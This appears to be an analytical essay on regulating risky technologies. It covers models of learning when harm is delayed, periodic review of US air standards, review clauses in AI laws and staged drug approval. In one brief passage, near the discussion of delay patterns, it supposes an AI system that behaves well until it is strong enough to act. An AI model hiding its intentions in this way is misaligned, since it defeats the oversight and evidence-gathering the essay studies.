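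Acemoglu and Lensman's results depend heavily on two assumptions. The first is that learning does not depend on adoption, so with slower growth the probability of disaster falls from 20 to 9 percent over 18 years in which no sector uses the technology. This is reasonable if misuse would show up in small-scale use or in laboratories anyway, which is roughly their defence. But if a disaster can happen only after wide use, nobody learns anything in those 18 years, and a little early use may be worth its risk as an experiment. They leave this case to future work. The second assumption is that the disaster is survivable. The economy continues afterwards, and the sectors that can return to the old technology do so. A risk-neutral planner then weighs the lost output like any other loss, which is a poor way to treat human extinction.

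The model also has no hidden damage. Everyone sees the disaster when it arrives, and until then nothing has gone wrong.

### The legacy of past exposure

*Catastrophes, delays, and learning* (Liski and Salanié, 2026) distinguishes the moment a catastrophe is triggered from the moment it occurs. It illustrates the difference with a skater on thin ice, who may hear a crack and have time to turn back before the ice breaks. In the paper's model, exposure can rise or fall, and if it ever exceeds an unknown threshold, a catastrophe will follow after a random delay. Unlike the skater, the planner gets no warning and sees only the catastrophe itself. The paper gives the example of the Greenland ice sheet, where warming may already have made catastrophic melting inevitable without anyone knowing.

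Suppose society takes one step, such as releasing an AI model more capable than any before it, and that the step had a probability F of crossing the threshold. If it did, the catastrophe arrives at a constant rate κ, so the mean delay is 1/κ and the chance of seeing nothing for t years is e^(−κt). A quiet period can then come about in two ways. Either the step was safe, with probability 1 − F, or it crossed the threshold and the catastrophe has not arrived yet, with probability Fe^(−κt). The legacy of past exposure, π, is the share of the total that belongs to the unlucky case:

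π(t) = Fe^(−κt) / (1 − F + Fe^(−κt))

If F is 20 percent and the mean delay is five years, the probability that the step has already set off a catastrophe is about 17 percent after one quiet year, 8 percent after five and 3 percent after ten. If the mean delay is six months, the probability falls to 3 percent after a single quiet year. With no delay it would fall to zero at once, and with an endless delay it would stay at 20 percent however many quiet years passed.

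The formula has the same form as the belief μ in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, but μ was a doubt about the technology as a whole, which only time could change. The legacy is a doubt about steps already taken, and every new step adds to it. Each step contributes its own term, and older steps contribute less. Suppose five steps each had a 4 percent chance of crossing the threshold, again with a mean delay of five years. The legacy is 8 percent if all five happened five years ago, 12 percent if they came one a year and the last was a year ago, and 17 percent if all five happened a year ago, although present exposure is the same in all three cases.

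With one such step a year, the legacy is 15 percent immediately after the fifth step. If everyone then stops, it falls to 6 percent after five more quiet years. If the yearly steps continue, it rises to 24 percent over the same five years, even though nothing has gone wrong. A developer that releases a stronger model every year and points to its clean record may therefore be adding to the legacy faster than the quiet years reduce it.

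### When more suspicion means more exposure

Liski and Salanié show that, when a planner suspects a catastrophe is on its way, the case for becoming more careful depends on whether a retreat would reduce the damage.

Let Q be the level of exposure, g(Q) the net gain from slightly more of it if catastrophes did not exist, and D(Q) the damage if the catastrophe occurs at that level. A planner who knew that nothing had gone wrong so far would worry about crossing the threshold. If h(Q) is the chance, per unit of extra exposure, that the next bit crosses it, the planner should stop where

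g(Q) = κ/(κ + r) × h(Q)D(Q)

The fraction κ/(κ + r) discounts the damage for the delay. With a five-year mean delay and a discount rate of 4 percent, it is 0.83. A planner who knew that the catastrophe was already coming would have no threshold left to fear, and would care only about how much worse each extra unit makes the damage, which is D′(Q). This planner should aim for the level where

g(Q) = κ/(κ + r) × D′(Q)

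Call these the stopping level and the bracing level. A real planner is somewhere between the two states of knowledge, and the cost of a little more exposure is a weighted average:

κ/(κ + r) × [(1 − π)h(Q)D(Q) + πD′(Q)]

If the damage is much the same whatever the level of exposure, D′ is small and the bracing level lies above the stopping level. If hD is 10 and D′ is 2, for example, the bracket is 10 with no suspicion, 8.4 with a legacy of 20 percent and 6 with a legacy of 50 percent. More suspicion lowers the expected harm from further exposure, because the harm it might cause is more likely to have been caused already. For a society that starts from low exposure, the best path never falls, and it ends somewhere between the two levels. The larger the legacy at that point, the higher the path ends. Liski and Salanié call this fatalism.

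In a simulated pandemic where the catastrophe is a breakdown of the health system, a planner who gives priority to the economy should let infections rise to 50 (in the simulation's units) if no breakdown can have been triggered yet, and to 110 if one is already certain. In a version of the model about carbon emissions, if past emissions are likely enough to have already triggered the catastrophe, it is best to emit at the maximum rate forever, which makes the catastrophe certain.

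A catastrophe that destroys everything at any level of exposure fits this case, and human extinction is the obvious example. But the fatalist conclusion also assumes that nothing people do after crossing the threshold can prevent the catastrophe or slow it down. Liski and Salanié keep the delay rate constant for tractability, and they point out that in an older family of models a planner can postpone the catastrophe by reducing exposure. For AI, the assumption holds for published weights but not for a model that its developer can still switch off. A regulator who requires developers to keep the ability to withdraw their models therefore keeps society in the case where action after the threshold can still help.

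### Retreating and coming back

If damage rises steeply with exposure, the bracing level lies below the stopping level, and the advice reverses. A planner with a large legacy should reduce exposure at once to limit the damage if the catastrophe comes. While exposure stays below levels already tried, each year without a catastrophe lowers the legacy. At some point the legacy is too small to justify keeping exposure low, and exposure rises again.

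If a society had already passed the stopping level, it returns to its previous maximum and goes no further. If it had not yet reached that level, it moves up to it and stays there. The size of the initial legacy affects how deep and long the retreat is, but not the final level. In the pandemic simulation with a planner who gives priority to lives, infections begin at 230. For initial legacies of 10, 50 and 90 percent, the best policy starts with a complete lockdown, and infections later return to 230. The lockdown lasts longer when the legacy is higher. Liski and Salanié derive this sequence from learning alone. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, commentators called a similar sequence "the hammer and the dance".

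A suspicion can be too weak to justify retreat. Suppose a unit of exposure is worth 1 and would add 2 to the damage if the catastrophe came. With the discount factor of 0.83, retreat is worthwhile only if the legacy exceeds 60 percent. Below that, a society already past the stopping level should stay where it is.

In the option-value models, a moratorium without research produced no information. When harm is delayed, such a moratorium does produce information, because people can observe whether the steps already taken turn out to be harmful. A pause in releases of more capable AI models would therefore have some value as information even if every laboratory stopped work, provided that any harm from earlier releases would appear during the pause.

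Liski and Salanié suggest that beliefs about the legacy could explain why similar Nordic countries responded so differently to Covid-19. Sweden's state epidemiologist, Anders Tegnell, thought the virus could not be contained, which resembles a high legacy and a fatalist policy. Finland and Norway imposed strict early measures, as if a breakdown could still be avoided. Excess deaths over three years were comparable. The theory fits these responses only loosely. In the fatalist case, a small legacy calls for a lower ceiling on infections, but never for a lockdown that reduces them. In the retreat case, a large legacy calls for the lockdown. The comparison also illustrates the theory without testing it, because nobody measured what the governments believed.

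### Officials who forget, and the case for a fixed cap

Calculating a legacy requires knowing when each past step happened. Guillouet and Martimort make the same point about pollution. If pollution rose long ago and then levelled off, years of survival suggest that it has not reached the danger point, but survival after a recent surge is very weak evidence of this. An official who looks only at the current level cannot tell the two cases apart.

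Guillouet and Martimort (2026), in *Institutional Design For Environmental Acts*, study what happens when officials do forget. In their model, crossing a tipping point creates a constant yearly risk of catastrophe, which is equivalent to the random delay above. Exposure can only grow. The tipping point has either already been crossed or lies some distance ahead, and each new official starts with the same belief about which is true, regardless of how many years have passed without a catastrophe. If that belief puts a 20 percent chance on the tipping point having been crossed, and the mean delay is five years, a planner who remembers would lower the chance to 8 percent after five years without a catastrophe, while a new official would start again at 20 percent.

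Because this model does not allow retreat, pessimism leads to fatalism. Officials who overestimate the chance that they have already passed the tipping point see little reason to hold back. A cap on early actions that applies whatever they believe then works better than leaving them free to adjust. Guillouet and Martimort prove this for cases where the possible tipping point ahead is either very near or very far. If officials are too optimistic, they hold back too much, and a minimum level of activity can be the better constraint. The proof covers a cap that lasts for a vanishingly short time at the start, so it does not show that a freeze of several years would help.

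Martimort and Guillouet (2020) made an earlier version of this argument in *Precaution, Information and Time-Inconsistency*, with such freezes in mind, for example a four-year Swiss ban on genetically modified crops. They found that a fixed cap is useless if people notice at once when they cross the tipping point, because the best plan then remains the best as time passes and a cap can only interfere with it. If the crossing is hidden, a decision-maker who judges by the current level alone keeps revising the plan upwards, and a cap can prevent this. However, the cap also does not adjust to whatever people learn while it lasts.

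The direction of the error is less certain than either paper suggests. In a 2024 version of their work, Guillouet and Martimort assumed instead that officials know the planned path but cannot see when a predecessor departed from it. Those officials were too cautious, though the loss was small in simulations. So forgetting can lead to too much exposure or too little, depending on what officials forget, and a regulator who cannot say which has no basis for choosing between a cap and a floor. Keeping good records avoids this choice, because officials in the model who could see past departures could follow the best path without any cap. Guillouet and Martimort expect that independent agencies with long horizons, or legally required procedures for learning, would reduce the need for blunt caps.

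### Asking somebody who already knows

Learning from one's own experience has a basic limit when some errors are permanent. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) illustrates this with a choice called "Heaven or Hell". One action leads permanently to high reward and the other to low reward, and the learner cannot tell in advance which is which, so no learner can be sure of doing well. Most mathematical guarantees for learning algorithms avoid the problem by assuming that the learner can recover from any mistake.

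Plaut and colleagues instead let the learner, an AI agent, ask a mentor to show what they would do in the current situation. The agent follows an ordinary learning method in situations that resemble ones it has met before, and asks the mentor otherwise. This requires what they call local generalisation, meaning that knowledge carries over between similar situations, but less reliably the more they differ.

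The measure of success is regret, the gap between the mentor's expected total reward and the agent's from the same starting point. Over T steps, both the regret and the number of questions grow more slowly than T, so the average shortfall per step and the frequency of questions shrink towards zero. An irreparable early error would reduce the reward for the rest of the run, so the guarantee can hold only if such errors become very unlikely as T grows.

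However, the bound on regret allows for slow learning. It grows as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. To halve the average shortfall that the bound allows, the agent needs 16 times as many steps when n is 1 and about four million times as many when n is 10.

It is hard to say who the mentor would be for a society facing a new hazard. A surgeon can supervise a surgical robot, and a specialist in pathogens can tell an AI developer which laboratory instructions are dangerous. In those cases, asking someone who knows is much easier than finding out directly. But nobody has experience of losing control of an advanced AI system, and if a step's effects are hidden for years, an expert watching the step may know no more than the person taking it. Local generalisation is also doubtful for frontier models,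 because the worry is that a more capable model will behave unlike its predecessors.

### Several actors and other kinds of delay

Liski and Salanié's planner controls all exposure. In AI, a developer that stops while its rivals continue does not get the falling legacy that a general stop would bring, only the benefit of adding nothing itself. Its restraint may still spread. In Liski and Salanié's two-country example, one country's commitment to stop emitting can lead the other to stop as well, whereas in the usual problem with shared resources, one party's restraint encourages the other to take more. They leave the general case open, and their example is more favorable to restraint than a market of firms, because both countries suffer the full catastrophe while each firm bears only a fraction of it.

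How much a quiet period reveals depends on the assumed pattern of delay. If the arrival rate is constant, the first week without visible harm is as informative as any other. But many harms, such as asbestos diseases, have a latent period during which nothing could show. The table compares three patterns of delay, each starting from a 20 percent chance that a step crossed the threshold.

| Quiet years | Constant rate, mean delay 5 years | 4 years' latency, then a constant rate with mean 1 year | Mean delay either 6 months or 20 years, equally likely |
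|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 20% | 12% |
| 5 | 8% | 8% | 9% |
| 10 | 3% | under 0.1% | 7% |

The first two patterns have the same average delay, but after four years suspicion has fallen to about 10 percent in one and has not changed in the other. In the last column, the absence of a catastrophe soon rules out the short delay but is hardly any evidence against the long one, so some suspicion persists.

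An AI system that behaves well until it is strong enough to succeed would be worse than any of these. It would produce quiet years as reliably as a safe system, so the suspicion would stay at 20 percent until the system acted. The same is true of any harm whose timing depends on what observers can see.

### When the prior is only a range

All these calculations start from an assumed probability. If experts can agree only on a range, some of the conclusions still hold across all of it. A quiet period of length t multiplies the odds that a step has triggered a catastrophe by e^(−κt), whatever their starting value. With a mean delay of five years, a range of 5 to 40 percent for a single step becomes 2 to 20 percent after five quiet years and 1 to 8 percent after ten. So the probability falls at every point in the range, and recent steps remain more suspect than old ones. The option to retreat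 is also worth having at every point, because a planner who does not need it can leave it unused.

Adoption is also gradual in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, but its timetable depends on the starting probability of catastrophe. With the slower-growing technology, the rule gives full adoption after about 24 years if that probability is 5 percent, 43 years if it is 20 percent, and 64 years if it is 50 percent.

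Whether suspicion that the threshold has already been crossed calls for more or less caution can depend on where in the range the probability lies. If the next step is very likely to cross the threshold, a planner who thinks nothing has happened yet will be extremely careful, and learning that it has already happened removes the reason for care, which favours fatalism. If the next step is unlikely to cross it, retreat looks better. In Liski and Salanié's simulated pandemic, the response switches when a 10 percent rise in infections (from the bracing level) has about a 3 percent chance of crossing the threshold. They assume a prior chance of about 7 percent, which leads to fatalism. Experts who could only say "somewhere between 1 and 10 percent" would not know whether to respond to suspicion with a lockdown or with more exposure.

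A more pessimistic prior does not always justify more caution. In the latest version of their model, Guillouet and Martimort compare a tipping point that is certainly still ahead with one that has a 90 percent chance of having already been passed. The best opening action is 0.59 in the first case and 1.85 in the second, close to the 2.0 that someone who ignored the future would choose. But under conditions they specify, putting more probability on tipping points just ahead makes the best opening action smaller. A higher estimate of risk can therefore support opposite policies, depending on whether the added risk comes from past actions or future ones.

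The safe interval between steps is sensitive to both the prior and the delay. If a step had a 20 percent risk of triggering a catastrophe, society must wait until the probability that one is still coming drops below 5 percent. That takes nearly eight years if the mean delay is five years, and about nine months if the mean delay is six months. If the step's risk was 40 percent, the longer wait becomes almost 13 years. After one year, the probability would be almost unchanged with the five-year delay and close to zero with the six-month delay, so evidence about delays, such as how long earlier incidents went unnoticed, is worth collecting before setting a review date.

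## Regulation with planned reviews

Planned adaptive regulation has three parts: a duty to review the rule by a set date, a programme that produces new evidence by then, and an authority able to change the rule. A review date is useful only with all three, but legislators often create the duty without the other two.

### How the United States reviews its air quality standards

The US air quality standards have all three parts and a record of more than forty years. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets national limits for six common pollutants in outdoor air. It must base them on public health and welfare alone, not cost, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program. In 1977 Congress required the EPA to review each standard every five years, starting in 1980. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, describe this requirement as a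 last-minute detail, added when the House and Senate reconciled their versions of the bill.

A review begins with EPA's research staff, who summarise the known effects of a pollutant on health. Outside specialists, organised by the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee, check whether the summary is sound and up to date. Policy officials then consider whether the evidence calls for a different limit and advise the head of the agency, who decides. If the limit changes, EPA identifies the areas that exceed it, and the states must bring those areas into compliance. The scientific work is somewhat separate from the office that runs the air pollution programme, so the people with a stake in the existing limit do not control how the evidence is summarised.

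The most important case is particulate matter, or soot. Officials first worried about visible black smoke and limited the total weight of particles in the air. Studies then linked smaller particles most strongly to disease, and EPA changed the standard to cover particles under 10 micrometres and later those under 2.5. Congress gave EPA more money for this research than the agency had requested. The National Research Council, an independent scientific body, guided a ten-year programme on the questions regulators would have to answer in the next reviews. The benefits at stake justified the expense. The White House budget office attributed about three-quarters of the estimated benefits of all US regulation to rules under the Clean Air Act, and one analyst attributed 90 percent of those benefits to controlling particles. If both estimates are right, controlling this one pollutant accounted for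 about two-thirds of the total.

The review cycle has never run on time. *Air Quality Standards* (1986), a report by Congress's auditor, GAO, found that EPA had reviewed and updated only one standard by the end of 1980. EPA finished two more reviews four years late and expected to finish the other three in 1989. McCray and colleagues add that it began several later reviews only after lawsuits led to court orders. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The EPA’s Dereliction of Duty* found that EPA had missed 84 percent of more than 1,000 Clean Air Act deadlines, by 4.3 years on average. Those deadlines cover every major programme for factories, power plants and other stationary sources, so the figure is only indirect evidence about the air quality reviews.

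The table shows the status of the reviews in April 2026, according to Jenner & Block's *NAAQS* (2026), a law firm's summary. Each due date is five years after the last review.

| Pollutant | Year of the current limit | Last review | Next review due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine particles | 2024 | 2024 | 2029 |
| Ozone | 2015 | 2020 | 2025 |
| Sulphur dioxide | 2010 | 2019 | 2024 |
| Nitrogen oxides | 2010 | 2018 | 2023 |
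| Lead | 2008 | 2016 | 2021 |
| Carbon monoxide | 1971 | 2011 | 2016 |

Five of the six reviews were overdue. Anyone may sue to force a late review, and in the past environmental groups often did. Jenner & Block found no such suit pending for any of the five, because the groups now expect a review to produce a worse standard than the current one. Enforcement of the statutory duty to review therefore depends on plaintiffs who expect a result they will like.

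The reviews have still changed policy. EPA has tightened some standards and relaxed others, and McCray and colleagues doubt that it would have shifted its focus from smoke to fine particles as quickly without the reviews. They also suggest that, given the pace of the science, reviewing the standards less often than every five years might be enough.

### Thirty-two candidates and five programmes

McCray and colleagues call such programmes planned adaptation and wanted to know how common they are. They started from a 1992 order by President George H. W. Bush that gave every agency 90 days to re-examine its rules. A later summary covering nearly 40 agencies yielded only eleven usable cases. Administrative lawyers, agency staff and others suggested twelve more, and nine government-wide initiatives brought the total to 32.

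McCray and colleagues then asked whether each initiative had taken place and had substantively changed existing rules. More than half failed this test. Six were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and the researchers could not confirm that any agency had kept them. Among the rest, they looked for both new evidence and a fresh decision. A few agencies had changed rules without studying their effects, while others had studied the effects but changed nothing. The highway safety agency, for example, published a series of evaluations of its past rules, but its staff knew of no case where it had used them to adjust a rule.

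The five remaining programmes covered air quality, aviation safety, the monitoring of medicines after approval, nutrition standards for people, and nutrition standards for animals. McCray and colleagues call the medicines programme, as it then stood, a weak form of planned adaptation because doctors had little reason to report side effects. The survey was informal and covered only the United States, mostly in health, safety and the environment, so it cannot reliably show how common planned adaptation was. But the researchers were looking for examples and found few, which suggests that the practice was rare.

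Reviews can follow accidents instead of a calendar, as they do in aviation safety. The National Transportation Safety Board keeps teams ready to investigate every civil aviation accident and sends its recommendations to the regulator. In 1974 cargo doors failed in flight on some DC-10 aircraft, and critics charged that the manufacturer, the regulator and the White House had resisted the Board's recommendations. Congress made the Board independent the next year. The Board has since issued more than 10,000 recommendations across all forms of transport, and the responsible authorities have carried out over 80 percent of them.

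In all five programmes, the people who assess the evidence are separate from those who decide on the rule. Outsiders imposed the arrangement in the three most prominent cases. Congress did so for air quality and aviation, and the pressure to strengthen drug monitoring came after public scandals over the painkiller Vioxx and other medicines. The nutrition programmes show that reviews can be delayed when stable funding ends. Experts once revised the human standards about every five years, but the National Institutes of Health stopped providing core funding in 1995. Since then, each review has had to wait until enough sponsors agree to pay, and the 2008 review of vitamin D and calcium needed nine sponsors.

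### Why agencies rarely reopen their rules

Lori Bennear and Jonathan Wiener of Duke University counted at least 20 US statutes that require reviews at fixed intervals, and at least 20 more that require them "periodically" or "from time to time". Their article *Pursuing Periodic Review of Agency Regulation* (The Regulatory Review, 2021) reports that agencies carry out these reviews inconsistently. Their interviews suggested that a review is more likely if a statute requires it and specifies the interval, and if the agency treats evaluation as continuous work rather than a report to finish by a deadline.

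Staff and money are part of the explanation. Officials told McCray and colleagues that they could barely pay for the analysis behind new rules and that re-examining old ones was a luxury. Revising a rule may also bring years of litigation, which officials can avoid by leaving it alone. After EPA lowered the limit for fine particles in February 2024, a group of states led by Kentucky soon challenged it, and the appeals court did not rule until June 2026. Admitting a mistake can also make an agency look weak or open to pressure, and inspectors find it harder to enforce a rule that may soon disappear.

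Groups that lose a regulatory dispute often don't ask for the decision to be reconsidered. Companies build plants around existing rules, and McCray and colleagues speculate that firms prefer a poor rule to a changing one. Public-interest groups may fear that richer opponents would win an endless dispute. IRGC's *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2016), a report on a conference in London, adds two worries raised by the political scientist Kenneth Oye, one of McCray's co-authors. Firms suspect that revisions will only make rules stricter, and regulators suspect that frequent changes will look arbitrary and feed demands for deregulation.

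Rules that nobody revisits can also be needlessly strict. At the same conference, Granger Morgan of Carnegie Mellon University described the extra metal that regulators once required in cast parts because they did not fully understand casting. Engineers now understand it well, but the requirement remains.

There is some economic support for stable rules. *Environmental Regulation with Innovation and Learning* models a polluting firm that invests in cleaner equipment before anyone knows how harmful its emissions are. If the regulator will update the rule later, the firm has a reason to distort its investment to influence the update. In this model, a fixed rule is better when there is little uncertainty, and a revisable rule is better when there is a lot. The risks of AI are highly uncertain, so this result favours revisable rules, though developers can shape the evidence that regulators will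 later rely on.

### How often to review, and whether to automate

Legislators rarely explain the intervals they choose. Bennear and Wiener say that reviews should be more frequent where conditions change quickly and less frequent where reviews are expensive. A simple model makes this more exact. Suppose a rule fits the facts when adopted, and the yearly loss from its being out of date then grows by c every year. A review costs K and restores the fit. If reviews come every T years, the average yearly cost is

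cT/2 + K/T

which is lowest when T = √(2K/c). If a review costs $25 million and the yearly loss grows by $2 million a year, the best interval is five years. If the facts change 25 times as fast, it is one year.

This assumes that the evidence is current when the new rule takes effect. If the evidence is already D years old, the additional loss is cD a year, whatever the interval between reviews. With a three-year delay, that loss is $6 million a year in the slow case, compared with $10 million for everything else, and $150 million a year in the fast case, compared with $50 million. A regulator of a fast-moving technology should therefore shorten each review before scheduling more of them.

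Another way to save time is to let the rule adjust without a new decision. In *Instrument Choice for Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies*, Bennear and Wiener distinguish adjustments that need action by the regulator from automatic ones, which they call intrinsic. The air quality reviews need such action. Bennear and Wiener's example of an automatic adjustment is a carbon market in the northeastern United States that releases extra permits from a reserve when the price reaches a set level. Automatic adjustment is faster, but it can change only what its designers thought of in advance, whereas a review by the regulator can redefine the problem, as EPA did when it moved from smoke to fine particles.

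Choosing between them depends on whether the net benefits of a rule are likely to change much, whether regulators have enough data to set thresholds now, and how politically difficult it would be to change the rule later. For AI, regulators have little basis for choosing thresholds, which favours discretion, but they may also find it hard to agree on a change later, which favours automatic adjustment. Bennear and Wiener also allow for hybrids. For instance, a law could tighten a limit automatically when a measurement crosses a threshold, and leave the choice of measurement to a regular review.

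### Extreme risks as a separate case

The formula for the review interval treats an outdated rule as a loss that the next review can stop, but some losses would leave nobody to carry out that review. In *Learning to Manage the Multirisk World*, Wiener (2020) generally supports adaptive regulation but makes an exception for risks that could end civilisation, because such events would be too rare for regulators to learn from and too destructive to wait for. Wiener considers these risks the strongest case for precautions, provided that somebody checks whether the precautions create a catastrophic risk of their own. Smaller disasters, such as regional ones, still allow a combination of prevention and learning.

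*Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026), published in September on George Washington University's regulatory studies site, builds this exception into a general scheme. It starts from the premise that emerging technologies, from climate technologies to AI, tend to begin with little information available and then change repeatedly, and that some could cause extreme harm or benefit. The paper recommends adaptive regulation as the default, with periodic reviews and continuing updates. For extreme outcomes, it recommends that regulators first specify which ones they mean, then use scenario planning to imagine them before they occur. It adds a category of "reactive" risks, which arise when developers or users respond to a rule by evading it or turning against it. For these risks, it advises regulators to prepare to cope with some harm as well as to prevent it.

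The division works well where officials can tell which activities carry extreme tail risks. They can sensibly write a rule about misleading chatbots as a default case and a rule about engineered pathogens as an exception. But the same model may serve as both a chatbot and a laboratory assistant, and its most dangerous abilities may become apparent only after release. Carpenter and colleagues object that nobody can complete the list of AI's possible harms. This objection also applies to scenario planning, which can lengthen the list without showing how much is still missing.

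A regulator who mistakenly places a technology in the default category may not discover the error until a catastrophe happens. Treating an ordinary risk as an extreme one is the safer mistake, since a later review can correct it. This suggests that officials should have to give reasons for moving a powerful model out of the exceptional category, and that moving one in should require less proof.

### Review clauses in AI law

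The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has the most elaborate review provisions of the AI laws discussed here. It went through one large revision before it was adopted. Schrepel's *Adaptive Regulation* (2026) recounts that the Commission's 2021 draft sorted AI systems by purpose, such as healthcare or policing. When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, a single model could serve all of these purposes, and the European Parliament responded with a separate chapter on general-purpose models. Schrepel argues that broad wording could not have solved the problem, and that legislators could make the change only because they had not yet passed the law.

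Under the final text, the Commission must consider every year whether to amend the lists of high-risk and prohibited uses, and it must evaluate broader matters such as governance and enforcement every four years. It can amend the high-risk list and the computing-power threshold for the most capable models by itself, but changing the definition of an AI system requires new legislation. The Act also created an AI Office and a board of national representatives. Schrepel compared eight European digital laws and found that the AI Act was exceptional in giving such a body a formal part in proposing improvements. But only the Commission can start a revision, so revisions depend on its staff and priorities.

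Schrepel also counts the Act as one of two laws with real indicators for revision, although Kolt and colleagues found that no framework specified what information should lead to a change. Both can be right, because the Act lists subjects for the Commission to examine, such as the resources of national authorities, the penalties they impose and new technological developments, but gives no value at which any rule must change.

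California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue. Because such thresholds quickly become outdated, the state's Department of Technology must assess every year whether the definitions still fit, with the first assessment due by 1 January 2027. The department must consider technological developments, scientific literature and the views of academics and industry, but it can only make recommendations to the legislature. Developers must also review their published safety frameworks at least once a year and explain any material change.

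New York's RAISE Act became law in December 2025, on the understanding that the legislature would amend it to resemble SB 53, and takes effect in 2027. It creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services that will publish annual reports and can make regulations. The office can therefore change some requirements without a new law, which California's department cannot do.

| Law | Duty to review | Source of new knowledge | Power to change the rule |
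|---|---|---|---|
| US air quality standards | EPA, every five years | Funded research, air monitors, outside scientists | EPA |
| EU AI Act | Commission, every one or four years, depending on the provision | Reports by authorities and developers, advice from the board | Commission for lists and some thresholds, legislators for the rest |
| SB 53 | Department of Technology, every year, for definitions | Incident reports and risk summaries from developers, published research | Legislature |
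| RAISE Act | New office, through annual reports | Incident reports and disclosures from developers | New office for regulations, legislature for the statute |

The knowledge column is the weakest for AI. All three laws collect information from developers, including reports of serious incidents, and the EU's regulatory sandboxes (supervised trials of AI systems) will add some evidence. But none of the laws has anything like the ten-year research programme on particles, in which independent scientists worked on questions chosen for the next review. Schrepel also notes that most of the information collected under the European laws arrives once a year or less often.

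### The postponement of Europe's high-risk duties

The EU made its first major amendment to the AI Act since the Act entered into force in 2026, outside the Act's own review cycle. The 2024 text had set August 2026 as the start date for duties on high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and the EU postponed it to December 2027. For AI built into regulated products such as toys, it postponed the date from August 2027 to August 2028.

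The Commission had proposed a delay in November 2025, mainly because European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that companies need to show compliance. Some member states had also not appointed the authorities that would enforce the duties. The revision therefore followed from new, relevant and easily checked evidence about readiness. Nobody could yet know whether the duties prevented harm or cost too much, because they had not applied to anyone.

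Political pressure for the delay was just as visible. Large companies had campaigned for a pause during 2025, and the Commission presented the delay as part of a programme to simplify digital law and make Europe more competitive. The Commission did not carry out a full impact assessment. The evidence was also compatible with other responses, such as interim guidance or an earlier start for the riskiest uses.

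The Commission's first version would have tied the start of the duties to the arrival of the standards, with a latest possible date. Parliament and the national governments chose fixed dates instead. This gave companies certainty, but the start date no longer depended on the standards, which had been the reason for changing the rule. Under the original design, the protections would have started sooner if the standards had been ready early.

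The same amending law also tightened the Act by banning AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent, after users of the chatbot Grok had made such images in large numbers. The ban responded to observed harm and passed within months. The two amendments drew on evidence about different things and were pushed by different groups. In both cases, evidence seems to have led lawmakers to reconsider the rules, while politics determined how far they changed them.

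### Revising downward

Critics of revisable rules point out that a procedure for strengthening a rule can also weaken it. In 2018 EPA announced plans to speed up its air quality reviews and disbanded a scientific panel that had advised its staff, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Ozone and Particulate Matter Air Standards*. In December 2020 it kept the existing limits for particles and ozone. After a change of president the agency reconsidered, and in 2024 it cut the annual limit for fine particles from 12 to 9 micrograms per cubic metre. After another change of president it asked a court to strike down the 2024 rule.

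Fuel economy is a second case. In 2012 the US government set targets for new cars up to 2025 and planned a mid-term review. Oil prices then fell far below the forecasts, which weakened the original justification, as the economist John Graham told the IRGC conference. EPA confirmed the targets in January 2017, just before a new president took office. It reversed that finding a little over a year later and then relaxed the targets. The planned review gave each administration a chance to reach the conclusion it preferred.

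Defenders reply that a rule without a review clause is no safer from politics. President Trump revoked the previous administration's executive order on AI without needing a review. They also argue that it is sometimes right to loosen a rule. Schrepel writes that a framework that can only tighten its rules risks over-regulation, while one that can only loosen them may lead to capture by industry. The casting rule is a small example of the over-regulation that results when nobody loosens a rule.

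The best argument for planned reviews is that they make an unjustified change harder, because they leave a public record of the evidence. The 2024 particle standard supports this. The scientific committee had unanimously found the old limit inadequate. A majority recommended between 8 and 10 micrograms and a minority between 10 and 11 (Jones, 2026, *PM2.5 violations after D.C. Circuit ruling*). EPA's limit fell within the majority's range. In June 2026 the federal appeals court in Washington unanimously refused the agency's request to abandon the standard (Daly, 2026, *Appeals court rejects Trump EPA bid to abandon rule restricting deadly soot*). EPA had argued that it should have weighed the cost to businesses, which the Clean Air Act does not make part of the decision.

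This protection is incomplete. The court kept the limit in place, but by April 2026 EPA had already missed its two-year deadline for naming the areas that exceed it, and the limit does little until EPA names them. The record also has to come from people the agency does not control, and an administration can dismiss some of them, as happened in 2018.

Legislators can make AI rules harder to relax than to tighten without forbidding relaxation. The EU AI Act already does this for its high-risk list. The Commission may remove a use from the list only if the use no longer poses a significant risk and its removal does not reduce the overall level of protection. Under SB 53, by contrast, California's Department of Technology may recommend a higher or a lower threshold on the same terms, and no independent committee has to publish its own finding before the legislature votes.

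## Approval in stages

Staged approval limits the scale of an activity until the evidence justifies more, whereas a planned review corrects a rule while the activity continues at full scale. Staged approval has its longest history in medicine, and some of the schemes that governments and companies now apply to AI borrow from clinical trials.

### What each trial phase can detect

Before testing a new drug on people in the United States, a company must send its laboratory and animal results to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and wait 30 days, during which the agency may block the trial. Phase 1 usually exposes 20 to 100 people, most of them healthy, and shows which doses cause obvious harm. Phase 2 gives the drug to as many as several hundred patients to see whether it seems to work. Phase 3 compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in roughly 300 to 3,000 patients, and the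 FDA then decides whether the company may sell the drug. After approval, phase 4 studies follow the drug in ordinary use.

Starting with small trials limits the harm from early mistakes. In London in 2006, six healthy men received the first human doses of an antibody called TGN1412. All six had life-threatening reactions within hours but survived, and the trial ended.

But small trials miss rare harms. If a drug harms each person independently with probability p, the chance that n people show no case at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that still leaves a 5 percent chance of seeing nothing satisfies n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

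p ≈ 3/n

Under the statistical rule of three, if none of 3,000 people suffers a particular harm, the true rate could still be as high as one in a thousand, at the usual 95 percent confidence level.

| People who took the drug without a case | Highest rate still plausible | Cases if a million people then take it at that rate | Chance of seeing at least one case of a harm that affects 1 in 10,000 |
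|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6% | 60,000 | 0.5% |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 | 3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 26% |
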